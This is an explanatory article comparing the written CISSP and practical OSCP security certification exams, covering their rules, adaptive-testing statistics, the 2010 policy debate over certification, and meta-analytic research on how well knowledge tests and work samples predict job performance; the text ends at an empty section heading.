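# Written and practical exams in security certification, and what they show about testing AI

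## What the CISSP and the OSCP ask of a candidate

In security certification, a private or professional body examines people who work in computer security and vouches for those who pass. Employers use the certificates to sort applicants, and some governments require them for certain posts. The exams come in two broad kinds. In a written exam, the candidate answers questions, now almost always on a screen. In a practical exam, the candidate does the work on real or simulated systems, which in this field often means breaking into test machines within a time limit. Security professionals have argued for years about which kind better measures a person's ability to do the job. The argument now applies to AI models too, because developers and outside evaluators test them with both exam questions and hacking tasks.

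The usual examples of written and practical security exams are those for the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) and the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP). The CISSP, which has the written exam, comes from ISC2, a non-profit membership body that reports more than 265,000 certified members and associates (ISC2, 2025). The OSCP, which has the practical exam, comes from the training company OffSec. The CISSP covers the whole of security management and engineering, while the OSCP covers one trade within that field, penetration testing, which is the authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Comparing holders of the two certificates therefore mixes differences in subject with differences in exam format.

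### A CISSP sitting

A CISSP candidate has three hours at a test centre to answer between 100 and 150 questions. The questions are multiple choice and what ISC2 calls "advanced item types", and the pass mark is 700 out of 1,000 points. They cover eight domains. Security and risk management has the largest weight, at 16%. Security architecture and engineering, communication and network security, identity and access management, and security operations have 13% each. Security assessment and testing has 12%, and asset security and software development security have 10% each.

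The number of questions varies because the exam is adaptive, which means the software picks each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. ISC2's *CISSP Computerized Adaptive Testing* describes the procedure. Everyone starts with a question well below the passing standard. After each answer, the software re-estimates the candidate's ability from all the answers so far and the difficulty of the questions, then selects a question that the candidate has roughly a 50% chance of getting right. Candidates can't go back to change an answer, since the later questions depend on it.

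ISC2 does not name its statistical model on that page, but the simplest model in common use, the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, shows why even odds are efficient. In that model, the chance that a person of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. Each answer adds P(1 − P) to the information about the candidate's ability. This product peaks at 0.25 when P is one half and is close to zero for a question the candidate is nearly certain to get right. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. After 75 questions with P at one half, the information is 18.75 and the standard error is about 0.23, so a 95% interval extends about 0.45 on either side of the estimate. A candidate 0.45 above the pass point would correctly answer about 61%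 of questions pitched at the pass point. Under this model, 75 questions are enough to settle the result for anyone estimated to get at least 61% or at most 39% of those questions right. Real intervals will be somewhat wider, because the software must also fill the quota for each domain and cannot always find a matching question.

Three rules decide when the CISSP exam ends. Once the candidate has answered 100 questions, the exam stops as soon as the software can place them above or below the passing standard with 95% confidence. If that never happens, it stops at 150 questions, and the result depends on the final estimate of the candidate's ability. If time runs out first, the candidate passes only if the estimate stayed above the standard throughout the last 75 scored answers, and anyone with fewer than 75 scored answers fails automatically. Every exam includes 25 unscored questions that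 are being tried out, and candidates cannot tell which ones they are.

Strong and weak CISSP candidates both get about half of their questions right, but strong candidates get harder ones, so the pass mark of 700 does not mean 70% correct. Strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Candidates who pass receive no numerical score, and those who fail receive only a rating for each domain.

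ISC2 has changed the length of the CISSP exam more than once. The older fixed exam had 250 questions and lasted six hours. In 2022, ISC2 lengthened the adaptive version to between 125 and 175 questions and four hours to try out more new questions (*Changes to the CISSP Exam Length Coming Soon*, 2022). It has since returned to the shorter form. ISC2 has used the adaptive format in every exam language since April 2024. It cites efficiency and security as reasons, the latter because each candidate sees a different selection of questions.

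ISC2's *CISSP Experience Waiver Updates* (2026) lists the requirements besides passing the exam: five years of full-time work in at least two of the eight domains, endorsement by somebody from the industry, an annual fee and a commitment to ISC2's code of ethics. A month of full-time work means at least 35 hours a week for four weeks. Part-time work and documented internships also count, with 2,080 part-time hours equal to one year. A relevant degree or approved certificate can replace one of the five years, but a candidate cannot combine them to replace two. ISC2's list of approved certificates, revised in April 2026, includes none from OffSec. Someone who passes the exam without the experience can become an Associate of ISC2 and has six years to gain it.

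### An OSCP sitting

The OSCP has no prerequisites, and candidates take it at home or in another suitable place, supervised remotely. They connect over a VPN to a small simulated network with six target machines, worth 100 points in total, and need 70 to pass. OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide*, last edited in April 2026, allows them 23 hours and 45 minutes to attack the machines.

Three of the targets are standalone machines worth 20 points each, with ten for getting in and ten for privilege escalation, which means turning an ordinary user's access into full control. The other three form an Active Directory set. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers, and attackers who get into a company network often go after it. The candidate receives a username and password for this set, as though a breach had already happened, and earns 10, 10 and 20 points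 for the three machines. Since the standalone machines total only 60 points, nobody can pass without some points from the Active Directory set. A candidate who completes that set can pass with only ordinary user access on each standalone machine.

An OSCP candidate proves a break-in with the contents of a short text file on the machine. An ordinary account can read one such file, and only an administrator can read another. The candidate types the contents into a control panel and takes a screenshot that shows both the file and the machine's network address. The panel doesn't show whether the entry is correct. Capture-the-flag tasks, the hacking exercises that evaluators often set for AI models, also use a hidden string as proof.

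OffSec bans commercial attack tools, automatic exploitation tools, mass vulnerability scanners and AI chatbots. Candidates may use Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks, against one machine of their choice. OffSec's stated aim is to evaluate skill in finding and exploiting weaknesses, "not in automating the process". Professional testers do use such tools, so the practical exam differs from the job in this respect. It also differs in that its targets were built to be breakable within a day. The 24 hours include sleep and meals, and OffSec tells candidates that anyone who needs to work the whole time needs more preparation. It suggests spending two to three hours on each standalone machine and four on the Active Directory set before moving on.

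When their time on the machines ends, OSCP candidates have another 24 hours to submit a penetration test report. A technically competent reader must be able to repeat every attack from it step by step. In its table of exam content, OffSec weights documenting findings at 33%, more than Active Directory (26%), privilege escalation (18%), identifying vulnerabilities (12%) or exploiting systems (11%). The report earns no points of its own, but poor documentation reduces the points for a machine, to zero if the screenshot is missing. Even this very practical exam therefore depends heavily on the kind of writing a client would pay for. OffSec emails a pass or fail result within ten working days.

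The OSCP exam took its present form on 1 November 2024. Under the earlier rules, candidates earned the 40 Active Directory points only by completing the whole set, and could add ten bonus points for course exercises. With those ten points and 60 from the standalone machines, they could reach the pass mark of 70 without breaking into Active Directory. OffSec removed the bonus points and introduced partial credit for the set. A pass now earns both the OSCP, which remains valid for life, and the new OSCP+, which lapses after three years unless the holder renews it, for example by passing a recertification exam.

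### The same fault in both styles

Two invented questions illustrate the difference between the formats. Both concern a file on a Linux computer that contains a password and that every user can read. Linux represents file permissions with three digits, one each for the owner, the owner's group and everyone else. In each digit, 4 means permission to read, 2 to write and 6 to do both.

A written exam might put it like this:

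> A configuration file contains a database password and has the permission mode 644. Which mode allows the owner to read and write the file and gives no access to anyone else?
> (a) 600  (b) 640  (c) 664  (d) 666

The answer is (a). A practical exam might put it like this:

> You have an ordinary user account on this server. A file on it contains a password that is visible to users who should not see it. Find the file, fix the fault without stopping the application that relies on it, and write a report that a colleague could use to repeat your work.

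The second candidate has to find the file and work out that its permissions are the problem. Mode 600 may then break the application if it runs under a different account from the file's owner, so the candidate has to notice this and change the owner too. Someone who knows the digits perfectly can get stuck at any of these steps, while someone who can't say what the digits mean might still succeed by copying the right command from old notes. The written question also takes only a minute, which leaves time to ask about a hundred other things.

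### How a certification body builds and defends an exam

A written exam of this type starts from a job task analysis, in which the certification body establishes what practitioners do. It typically surveys them, asking them to rate how often each task comes up and how much harm results from doing it badly. The certification body uses the ratings to write a weighted content outline, such as the CISSP's, which has eight domains. ISC2 repeats its analysis at regular intervals and updates the exam based on the results.

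Question writers then work to the outline. New questions first appear unscored in live exams, and each CISSP sitting includes 25 of them. The certifying body learns from the answers how hard each question is and whether strong candidates do better on it than weak ones. It can discard a question that fails on either count before it affects anyone's score.

ISC2's exam page gives the pass mark but not the method used to set it. In a common method, named after the American psychologist William Angoff, a panel of practitioners imagines a barely competent candidate and estimates that person's chance of answering each question correctly. If the estimates for five questions are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, they add up to 3.0, and the pass mark is three out of five. A pass mark set this way depends on the panel's collective judgement, however exact the number looks.

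Accreditation is an outside check on the organisations that run these exams. The international standard is ISO/IEC 17024. ISO (2026) published its third edition in March 2026, replacing the 2012 edition. The standard sets requirements for certification bodies on impartiality, security, the conduct of exams, appeals and recertification. The new edition also covers the use of AI in the certification process, where ISO expects bodies to validate the output and keep appropriate human oversight. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) assesses bodies against the standard. The CISSP was the first information security certificate to meet it, and all nine ISC2 certificates now have ANAB accreditation. Accreditation also has commercial value because, as ANSI describes it, the US Defense Department's programme for qualifying its cyber staff accepts only certificates that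 ANAB has accredited under this standard.

These steps are good reason to believe that the CISSP exam covers what security professionals do and that ISC2 runs it consistently, but they are not evidence that people who score higher do better work afterward. Neither ISC2's exam outline nor its account of adaptive testing compares scores with later performance. Employers could not easily make that comparison either, since everyone who passes gets the same result.

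Less is public about how the OSCP was developed and validated. OffSec publishes the content weights, a statement of scope and the criteria for certification, and its *OSCP+ Candidate Handbook* has entries for a body of knowledge and a list of authoritative references. Its exam guide and preparation advice do not describe a survey of working penetration testers, a method for setting the 70-point passing score, or a study of how OSCP holders perform afterwards. The case for the exam rests mainly on its resemblance to the work. In *Offensive Security Online Exam Proctoring* (2018), OffSec wrote with some pride that it had gone "against the common certification standards" with its hands-on model. By 2024 its position had shifted, and one reason it gave for the new exam format was that it would enable the OSCP to meet ISO 17024. It is unclear whether the OSCP has since been accredited.

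Practical exams can be accredited. ANAB's *ECC Accreditation Certificate* (2024) shows that EC-Council, another certification body, gained accreditation for its written Certified Ethical Hacker exam in 2012 and for a separate practical version in December 2023.

### Mixed forms

Several bodies combine written and practical exams. CompTIA, which offers the common entry-level certificate Security+, mixes multiple-choice questions with performance-based ones, in which the candidate might arrange firewall rules or match log entries to attacks on a simulated screen. GIAC, the certification arm of the training company SANS Institute, includes CyberLive tasks in some of its exams, in which the candidate works with real programs on virtual machines. Cisco's CCIE, a senior certificate for network engineers, requires candidates to pass a written exam before they attempt an eight-hour lab.

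How an exam combines its written and practical parts affects what can be learned from the results. A CCIE holder has passed a written exam and a lab exam separately. CompTIA combines multiple-choice questions and simulations into a single score, so a candidate can make up for poor simulations with good multiple-choice answers, and a reader cannot tell from the score whether that happened.

### Three terms for judging a test

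Personnel psychologists, who study how well selection methods work, call the outcome that a test should predict the *criterion*. For a driving test, it might be the number of crashes a new driver has in the first two years. For a test of job applicants, it is most often a supervisor's rating of their work, which is convenient but only as good as the supervisor's judgement.

The *validity coefficient* is the correlation between test scores and the criterion, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. Suppose a restaurant owner asks applicants to cook an omelette, marks each one, and rates the cooks after six months. If the marks have no bearing on the ratings, the coefficient is 0. If it is 0.5, a cook whose omelette was one standard deviation better than average will tend to earn a rating half a standard deviation above average. The test would then help the owner choose cooks,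 though some of those she hired would still do poorly.

*Reliability* is the degree to which a person would get the same score from a different set of questions, tasks or scorers. A bathroom scale that reads 70 kilos and, a minute later, 74 has poor reliability. Exams have the same trouble when a candidate's result depends on which questions happened to come up, and here the two formats pull apart. A standard formula gives the reliability of a test made of k similar parts, when the scores on any two parts have correlation r, as

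kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If two multiple-choice questions correlate at only 0.05 and two target machines at 0.30 (both values are invented), each machine is far more informative than a question. But 75 questions still give a reliability of about 0.80, while six machines give 0.72. A day-long hacking exam can therefore be slightly less reliable than three hours of questions. The reliability of an exam like the OSCP could be lower than 0.72, since three of its machines are linked and so are not three separate trials.

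Reliability also limits validity, because a test cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. With the invented figures, the limits are 0.89 for the questions and 0.85 for the machines. That gap would hardly settle the dispute by itself. Neither ISC2's exam outline nor OffSec's guide reports the actual reliability of its exam.

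## The argument over certification since 2010

People arguing over certification have mostly relied on expert judgement because they lack figures on how certificate holders later perform at work. Expert judgement is good evidence on some points. For example, an experienced practitioner can read an exam outline and tell whether it covers the job or leaves out an important task.

Experience is much weaker evidence of how well an exam predicts performance. Suppose 90 of a manager's 100 staff held a certificate, and she remembers ten people who did badly, eight of them certified. About 9% of the certified staff did badly, against 20% of the others, but if she thinks only of those ten, the certificate looks like a bad sign. She also never sees the work of applicants she turned away. An honest, well-informed manager can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from the one that full records would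 support.

### The CSIS commission's complaint

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, convened a commission to advise the incoming US president on cybersecurity. Karen Evans and Franklin Reeder, both former officials of the White House budget office, wrote up its findings on the workforce in *A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity* (2010). They reported the commission's consensus that the certification system "creates a dangerously false sense of security", because people and employers were spending scarce money on credentials that did not demonstrably improve their ability to deal with risks. The credentials also rewarded expertise in documenting compliance with policy and law, when employers needed people who could prevent, find and stop attacks.

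The charge about compliance concerns exam content, which experts are well placed to judge. It does not fit the current CISSP well. Security and risk management, the domain closest to compliance, has 16% of the weight, and most of the rest goes to subjects such as network security and software development. The charge is stronger if it means that a candidate can answer questions on network security without ever having stopped an intrusion.

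The complaint that credentials do not improve anyone's ability is weaker, because it treats an exam as if it were a course. It is sensible to require drivers to take an eye test even though the test does not improve their sight. A certificate is useful to an employer if its holders do better work than people without it, and Evans and Reeder had no figures on whether they do.

The commission's evidence consisted of cases and estimates. *H4CKER5 WANTED*, a 2014 RAND Corporation study by Libicki, Senty and Pollak, recounts the most vivid case. The US Departments of Commerce and State both complied with the federal security rules, and both ran software with flaws that nobody had yet patched. The State Department had built a team of network investigators and security programmers, which detected the attack on its systems within moments. The case is a good argument for employing skilled technical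 staff and against mistaking compliance for security, but it has little bearing on exam formats because it does not establish which certificates either department's staff held. The commission also relied on an estimate by Jim Gosler, a veteran of US intelligence, that the country had about 1,000 people with the specialised skills it needed and should have 10,000 to 30,000.

Evans and Reeder wanted technically rigorous certificates with a demanding educational part and a monitored practical part. In the longer term, they wanted an independent board of examiners to certify people by specialty, such as forensics or network operations. They compared security to 19th-century medicine, when many practitioners were self-taught and only some knew what they were doing. Robinson (2010) pointed out in *In the future, everyone may be a cybersecurity professional* that the commission listed nine key roles,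 including systems administrator and technical writer, so its plan reached well beyond people who thought of themselves as security staff. SC Media reported that Evans also wanted the government to publish a classification of core roles and skills as the basis for certificates. A job task analysis serves the same purpose for a single exam.

### ISC2's reply

Hord Tipton, then ISC2's executive director and formerly chief information officer of the US Interior Department, responded on behalf of the certifiers. He accepted that the government was short of skilled people, but objected in Nextgov's *Solving the Shortage of Cyber Pros* (2010) that the commission had offered no data showing fatal flaws in certification. He was right, though ISC2 did not provide data on how its certificate holders performed either.

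Tipton objected more strongly to the commission's draft proposal to license security professionals like accountants and doctors. He told Kubota, a reporter for Federal News Radio, that a board which made it illegal to practise without a licence would set back efforts to meet the shortage. He also said that examining hundreds of thousands of people who, in his view, already had the skills would take time and money. The commission's own estimate of the shortage made his objection hard to dismiss, because licensing would keep people out immediately, while any improvement in training would take years to produce more professionals. The commission softened some of its recommendations after the industry responded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity professionals see skills gap in federal government*, but kept the board of examiners as a long-term goal.

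Tipton also argued that employers misread certificates. In *Next In Cybersecurity Certifications* (Hoover, 2010), he said of the idea that a CISSP holder is an expert in everything, "we don't sell it that way". Elsewhere he said that many organisations had put certificate holders in the wrong jobs, and that certification bodies had not done enough to match each certificate to a role. If he was right, employers could hire badly even when the exam was sound. However, a certifier profits when employers ask for its certificate in more jobs than it suits, so ISC2 had little reason to correct them.

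ISC2 then polled about 700 security professionals in government and industry. In the most widely reported result, 69% answered no to a question that Kubota quotes as "Do you believe a government-run Board of Examiners would close this gap", the gap being between existing certification programmes and the skills that workplaces need. The question was about whether a board would work, but some press accounts reported the answer as opposition to having one. The board in the question was also different from the one the commission wanted. According to Nextgov's *Debate swirls on overhauling cybersecurity certifications* (2010), CSIS proposed a nonprofit body with members from companies, universities and government, so someone who distrusted a government agency could answer no and still like that plan.

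The other answers were less one-sided. Almost 49% of respondents opposed licensing, more than twice as many as supported it, and 52% opposed an emphasis on technology-specific certificates. But *Cyber-Security Job Development Challenges Highlighted in Survey* (Prince, 2010) also reported that 48.3% saw a gap between certification programmes and the skills needed at work. Although the leading certifier ran the poll, about 40% agreed with the commission's harshest charge, that current certificates create a false sense of security.

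If ISC2 had drawn its 700 respondents at random, the margin of error on the 69% would be about 3.4 percentage points. The makeup of the sample is a bigger source of uncertainty. ISC2 was asking about its own product, and anyone who had paid for a certificate had something to lose from a new system. The press reports do not give the share of respondents who held an ISC2 certificate or describe how ISC2 chose them. The poll is decent evidence that many practitioners did not want a government board, but it cannot show whether certificates identify capable people, because it only collected opinions.

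Some observers saw a potential conflict of interest on the commission's side too, Hoover reported, because several people who wrote its report had helped to set up the nonprofit National Board of Information Security Examiners. The board's head, Mike Assante, said it aimed to use more advanced performance-based testing, perhaps in simulated environments, and not to compete with existing certificates. Both sides were also lobbying Congress. One bill would have required security staff in government and critical infrastructure to hold a certificate under a national programme within three years. It did not become law, and the United States still has no general licence to practise security.

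### The National Research Council's criteria

The US Department of Homeland Security paid for a calmer study of the question, *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce* (2013), by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on scientific matters. The council appointed a committee of eight, which held three workshops and heard "almost every imaginable point of view". The report covers "professionalisation", which includes certificates, licences, degrees, apprenticeships and codes of ethics.

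The committee would professionalise an occupation only if it passes two tests. Its knowledge, duties and career paths must be fairly well defined and stable, and there must be credible evidence of a deficiency in its workforce that the proposed measure would remedy. Even then, the benefits have to outweigh the costs, and the National Research Council lists three trade-offs to consider:

- **Supply.** A requirement can attract people by making a career visible, but it also keeps some out and can drive away people who moved into security from general IT work.
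- **False certainty.** A certificate gives an employer information about a candidate, but employers who rely on it too heavily may reject some of the best people, including self-taught hackers.
- **Obsolescence.** A standard may be out of date by the time everyone has agreed on it, and some people stop learning once they have qualified.

The validity coefficient shows how large the risk of false certainty can be. Suppose scores and job performance both follow the usual bell curve and correlate at r. The chance that someone in the top half on the test is also in the top half on the job is then

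1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

If test scores correlate with job performance at r = 0.5, an employer who hires only from the top half of the scores still gets one person in three who turns out below average, and one in three of the people she rejects would have been above average. At r = 0.3, both figures rise to about 40%. The test is still worth using in both cases, but a certificate that reports only a pass doesn't show how often it will be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to a practical exam.

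Digital forensics for use in court was the one case for professionalisation that the committee found compelling and widely accepted. The work is narrow and follows set procedures, though even some agencies that employed examiners did not favour outside certification. The committee thought security engineering was not yet reliable enough to support licensing across the field, and suggested encouraging certificates rather than requiring them while workers were scarce. More than a decade later, IANS Research's *The Cybersecurity Skills Gap Isn’t What You Think* (2026) repeats the warning that hiring from lists of certificates may screen out strong candidates.

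The committee is less helpful on the choice between written and practical exams. The Department of Homeland Security had asked it to consider performance-based measures, but it left out performance assessment because nobody had raised it at the workshops, even though one of its members, Kevin Murphy, was a prominent personnel psychologist. Its advice on obsolescence does bear on the choice. It recommends testing fundamental concepts as far as possible, and a written exam can cover these more easily than an exam built around particular software. It also recommends recertification and narrower specialties, which are compatible with either format.

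### The case for written exams

In one week, a hospital's head of security may review a supplier's contract, decide who can open patient records and question an engineer's plan for the network. A practical exam on all of that would take days for each candidate, while a written exam can cover it in an afternoon. Every candidate takes the written exam under the same conditions, and if the questions are multiple choice, the scorer's opinion doesn't affect the result.

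Cost is a strong argument for multiple-choice exams. Morris, Spires and colleagues (2024), a working group in the US government's cybersecurity education programme (NICE), note that these exams let an organisation assess many candidates against a known baseline at minimal cost. They then describe what a practical assessment would require for one task from the programme's catalogue of security work, identifying the tactics of a threat. The examiners must decide what knowledge and skills the task needs, choose a format, write a scoring guide, set levels of proficiency, and check that the work is the candidate's own and that a second expert would give the same score. The role that includes this task has nearly 30 tasks.

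An exam that costs the examiner little can reach people in many places and test them again every few years, though the candidate's fee may still be high. Studies of job knowledge tests in other occupations also support the case for written exams, since scores on those tests correlate with supervisors' ratings.

Written exams are weakest for jobs that depend on practical skill. Vernon Ross, who ran talent development at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, told Hoover that some people are very good at taking exams, but "that's only one piece of it". ISC2's case for its format does not address this problem. When ISC2 moved more of its certificates to adaptive testing in 2025, it promised a more precise measurement of ability. That is a claim about reliability, and a reliable written exam may still not show whether someone can do the job.

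### The case for practical exams

In 2010 Alan Paller, then director of research at the SANS Institute, argued bluntly for practical exams. He told Dark Reading that someone could comfortably pass any of the common security certificates and be lost if asked to take apart the malware that had just attacked industrial equipment made by Siemens. He did not blame the exam writers. He said certificates had measured soft skills, which were enough 25 years earlier, before states and organised criminals made the work seriously technical. SANS sells technical training and, through GIAC, certificates, so his employer stood to benefit from the argument.

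The companies that sell practical exams make the same argument. Hack The Box, whose main business is online hacking labs, promotes its penetration testing certificate as hands-on, as OffSec does with the OSCP. Hack The Box gives candidates ten days to attack a simulated company network and report on it to a commercial standard. Neither company is a neutral judge of whether practical exams are better, but their exams do produce a record of the candidate doing the work, which a written exam can't.

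The real disagreement is over how much follows from that record. An OSCP pass is close to proof that the candidate broke into the exam machines on one day. An employer who wants to know whether she will manage on its own systems next year has to infer that from a sample, as with a written exam. The practical exam's tasks are more like the job, but they give the employer fewer observations. So it is reasonable to say that only a practical exam shows directly that someone can do a piece of the work. But the broader claim that only a practical exam tells an employer anything about ability is wrong if answers to written questions predict performance at all.

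A fail in a practical exam is also harder to interpret than a pass, because the candidate may lack the skill or may have spent six hours on one obscure fault that never comes up in real work.

Penetration testing suits practical exams unusually well, since retrieving a hidden string from the target machine proves that the attack succeeded. In many other security jobs, a judge has to decide whether the work was done well, such as whether an analyst correctly identified an attacker's tactics or a manager accepted the right risk. For those jobs, a practical exam brings back the disagreement between scorers that a multiple-choice exam avoids.

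Even CSIS, which kept pressing for technical training, did not treat hands-on work as a substitute for knowledge. In 2019, its *The Cybersecurity Workforce Gap* reported that employers found graduates lacked both practical experience and a basic understanding of computing. One programme CSIS admired, a ten-week retraining academy in the UK, started with three-quarters theory and ended with only practical work.

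### The case for supervised experience

Written and practical exams last hours or, at most, days, so they cannot show whether someone stays calm through a month-long incident, tells a client about a mistake, or asks for help before damaging a working system. The National Research Council lists a sustained period of mentored experience among the usual marks of a profession, alongside passing a test of knowledge or performance. Doctors, whom Evans and Reeder held up as the model, pass exams and work under supervision before they practise alone.

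In a 2011 article that Libicki and colleagues summarise, Assante and David Tobey also argued that skills should not be confused with knowledge, and that a capable professional needs at least 10,000 hours of practice. The CISSP requires five years of full-time work, which is about 10,400 hours at 40 hours a week. So the certificate that critics most often call a paper exercise already requires long experience. But nobody from ISC2 watches the candidate work, and an employer may keep someone on for five years without that person becoming good at the job.

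The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, offers the clearest example of learning under supervision. Libicki and colleagues found that about 80% of its hires are entry-level, and that some then spend up to three years in its internal schools. When the agency asks supervisors after six months, they report being very happy with their new staff. That is encouraging, but it is the agency's own account, and the agency can choose from applicants attracted by its prestige. Few of the people it hires leave, so it benefits from what it spends on training them. In the same RAND study, Libicki and colleagues note that smaller employers fear losing staff they have trained at great expense.

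Morris and colleagues describe the same trade-off for apprenticeships. Apprentices learn by doing real work with experienced colleagues, often without written tests, but this takes a lot of labour from both sides. Supervision also replaces an exam score with a supervisor's judgement, and supervisors differ in what they notice and how strict they are. Requiring experience before entry adds another problem, because applicants need the experience to get the job that would give it to them. ISC2's Associate status eases this a little by letting people pass the exam before they have the experience.

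### What governments have chosen

Directive 8570, which dates from 2004, and the manual that followed it sorted the US Defense Department's security staff into categories and levels and required an approved certificate for each. The CISSP qualified its holders for several of the senior levels. At one point, the department required network defenders to hold the Certified Ethical Hacker certificate. Managers could easily check compliance by looking up a name on a list. But the commission's complaint applied here too, because a person could meet the certification requirement without anyone having assessed them in their own job.

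The department has since replaced it with the 8140 series, whose qualification manual came out in February 2023. Staff now belong to defined work roles, each with basic, intermediate and advanced levels. They can earn a foundational qualification through education, training or a certificate. They must also complete an on-the-job qualification by showing under supervision that they can perform the role where they work, and they must keep up their learning each year. The change meets Evans's call to define roles first and addresses Tipton's admission that certifiers had matched certificates to roles badly.

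The UK has adopted a similar arrangement for penetration testers who work on government systems under CHECK, a scheme run by the government's National Cyber Security Centre. For years, testers earned their status in the scheme largely by passing technical exams, including demanding practical ones. The centre now ties that status to professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, a chartered body that also awards titles in other security specialties. The council assesses applicants' experience, communication and integrity as well as their technical knowledge, and a practical exam can supply part of the evidence.

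The American department started from certificates and the British centre from hands-on exams, and both added a judgement of the person's record at work. Their agreement is some evidence for the change, because both organisations suffer when an unqualified person gets through. But it is still expert judgement, and neither organisation based its change on a trial in which some staff qualified under the old rules and others under the new. Both governments also have large workforces with supervisors on hand, which makes on-the-job assessment far cheaper for them than for a small company hiring its first security specialist. Such a company may have nobody able to judge the work, and so may have to rely on an exam.

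## Knowledge tests and work samples as predictors of job performance

By 1998, personnel psychologists had about 85 years of studies comparing people's test scores with their job performance. Neither side in the certification dispute had this kind of evidence, although none of the studies concerns a security certificate. The studies cover two types of test that resemble the two types of exam. The CISSP exam is close to a *job knowledge test*, which is a written test of what a particular job requires people to know. The OSCP exam is close to a *work-sample test*, in which people perform actual tasks from the job under standard conditions and experts in the occupation help to design the scoring.

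A single study of this sort rarely shows precisely how well a test predicts job performance. The studies of job knowledge tests described below had 67 people each on average. If a study of that size finds a validity coefficient of 0.31, the 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.51, so the test could be anywhere from nearly useless to very good. Psychologists therefore combine many studies in a *meta-analysis*, which averages their results and usually gives larger studies more weight.

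### The figures that employers learned

*Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) reported a mean validity of 0.54 for work-sample tests and 0.53 for tests of general cognitive ability, which measure reasoning rather than knowledge of any trade. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) compared 19 ways of choosing staff and reported validities of 0.54 for work samples, 0.51 for cognitive ability tests and 0.48 for job knowledge tests.

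Researchers had cited the 1998 paper more than 6,500 times by 2023, and its numbers were used in hiring advice. The NSW Public Service Commission's *Validity of assessment methods in predicting job performance*, written for government employers in New South Wales, Australia, ranks work samples first among single methods and cites Schmidt and Hunter as its source. Supporters of practical exams could use this ranking to claim a small advantage.

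Both figures were based on weak evidence. The work sample figure came from a 1974 narrative review by Asher and Sciarrino, written before meta-analysis existed. The job knowledge figure came from a 1972 technical report on tests for petroleum industry jobs.

### Rebuilding the work-sample figure

*A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) re-examined the literature behind the 0.54 estimate and found three faults that tended to distort or inflate it.

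The simplest problem was that Asher and Sciarrino had counted some standardised job knowledge tests as work samples, along with situational judgement tests, in which people choose a response to a described problem at work. This is a serious fault for anyone comparing written and practical exams, because part of the evidence for practical tests came from written ones.

Another fault was that some studies analyzed only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring thirds of the people tested. Leaving out the middle third exaggerates the spread of scores, which inflates the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.26 and scores follow a bell curve, leaving out the middle third widens the spread of test scores by about 21% and raises the correlation to about 0.31.

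The third fault had the largest effect. In some studies, the people who judged job performance already knew the test scores or had run the test themselves. A supervisor who has just watched an employee repair an engine badly is likely to remember it when filling in the rating form. Roth and colleagues averaged six results with this fault and got a correlation of 0.69, far above anything they found in sound studies.

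Roth and colleagues then set rules for which studies to keep. The people tested had to be real applicants or employees, and they had to perform tasks rather than describe what they would do. Whoever rated their job performance could not also have rated or supervised the test. This left 54 studies with 10,469 people, and the average observed correlation fell to 0.26. Correcting for errors in measuring job performance raised it to 0.33.

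The lower figure hardly changed when performance was measured objectively, such as by output, instead of by a supervisor's rating. Military and civilian studies also gave similar results. Older studies gave somewhat higher figures, with those published up to 1982 averaging 0.31 before correction and later ones 0.25. On these figures, work-sample tests still predict job performance, but much less well than employers had been told.

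### Knowledge tests and the correction for unreliable ratings

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, audited the whole list of selection methods in the same way. For job knowledge tests, they replaced the petroleum report with a 1993 meta-analysis by Dye and colleagues, which covered 164 studies with a mean observed correlation of 0.22. Many of those studies used a test that had little to do with the job, such as a mechanical test for stenographers. In the 59 studies whose test suited the job, the correlation was 0.31.

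If every study counted equally, the other 105 would average about 0.17, so a knowledge test predicts performance nearly twice as well when it is written for the job in question. The CISSP exam covers eight domains and fits a job that draws on all of them better than it fits a job in penetration testing, so an employer should expect it to predict performance less well for the penetration tester.

The 0.31 is the correlation with a flawed yardstick, usually one supervisor's opinion. Two supervisors who rate the same people often disagree. Sackett and colleagues assume that their ratings correlate at 0.60, and they use that number as the reliability of the criterion. Errors in the ratings blur the link between the test and the work, and a standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without them:

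corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the criterion)

For job knowledge tests, dividing the observed correlation of 0.31 by the square root of the reliability of the performance measure (0.60) gives 0.40. The same correction raises the correlation for work samples from 0.26 to about 0.34. Roth and colleagues got 0.33 because they used a reliability of 0.80 for studies with objective performance measures, which have less error to correct.

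The corrected correlation between test scores and job performance depends on the reliability assumed for supervisors' ratings. Many psychologists use 0.52, which gives a correlation of 0.43 for job knowledge tests. A National Academy of Sciences committee that reviewed a government aptitude test preferred 0.80, which gives 0.35. Supervisors agree less when they rate people in complex jobs, and one meta-analysis found a reliability of 0.48 for those ratings. If security work counts as complex, the corrected correlations would be about 0.45 for knowledge tests and 0.38 for work samples.

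Kevin Murphy, the personnel psychologist on the National Research Council committee, was one of a minority who argued against correcting for disagreement between raters in this way. Two supervisors may see different parts of a person's work, so some of their disagreement may reflect real differences in what they saw rather than error. Still, the correction is close to standard practice, and it affects the two kinds of test almost equally. Without it, both figures are lower and knowledge tests are still slightly ahead, at 0.31 against 0.26 for work samples.

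### Range restriction

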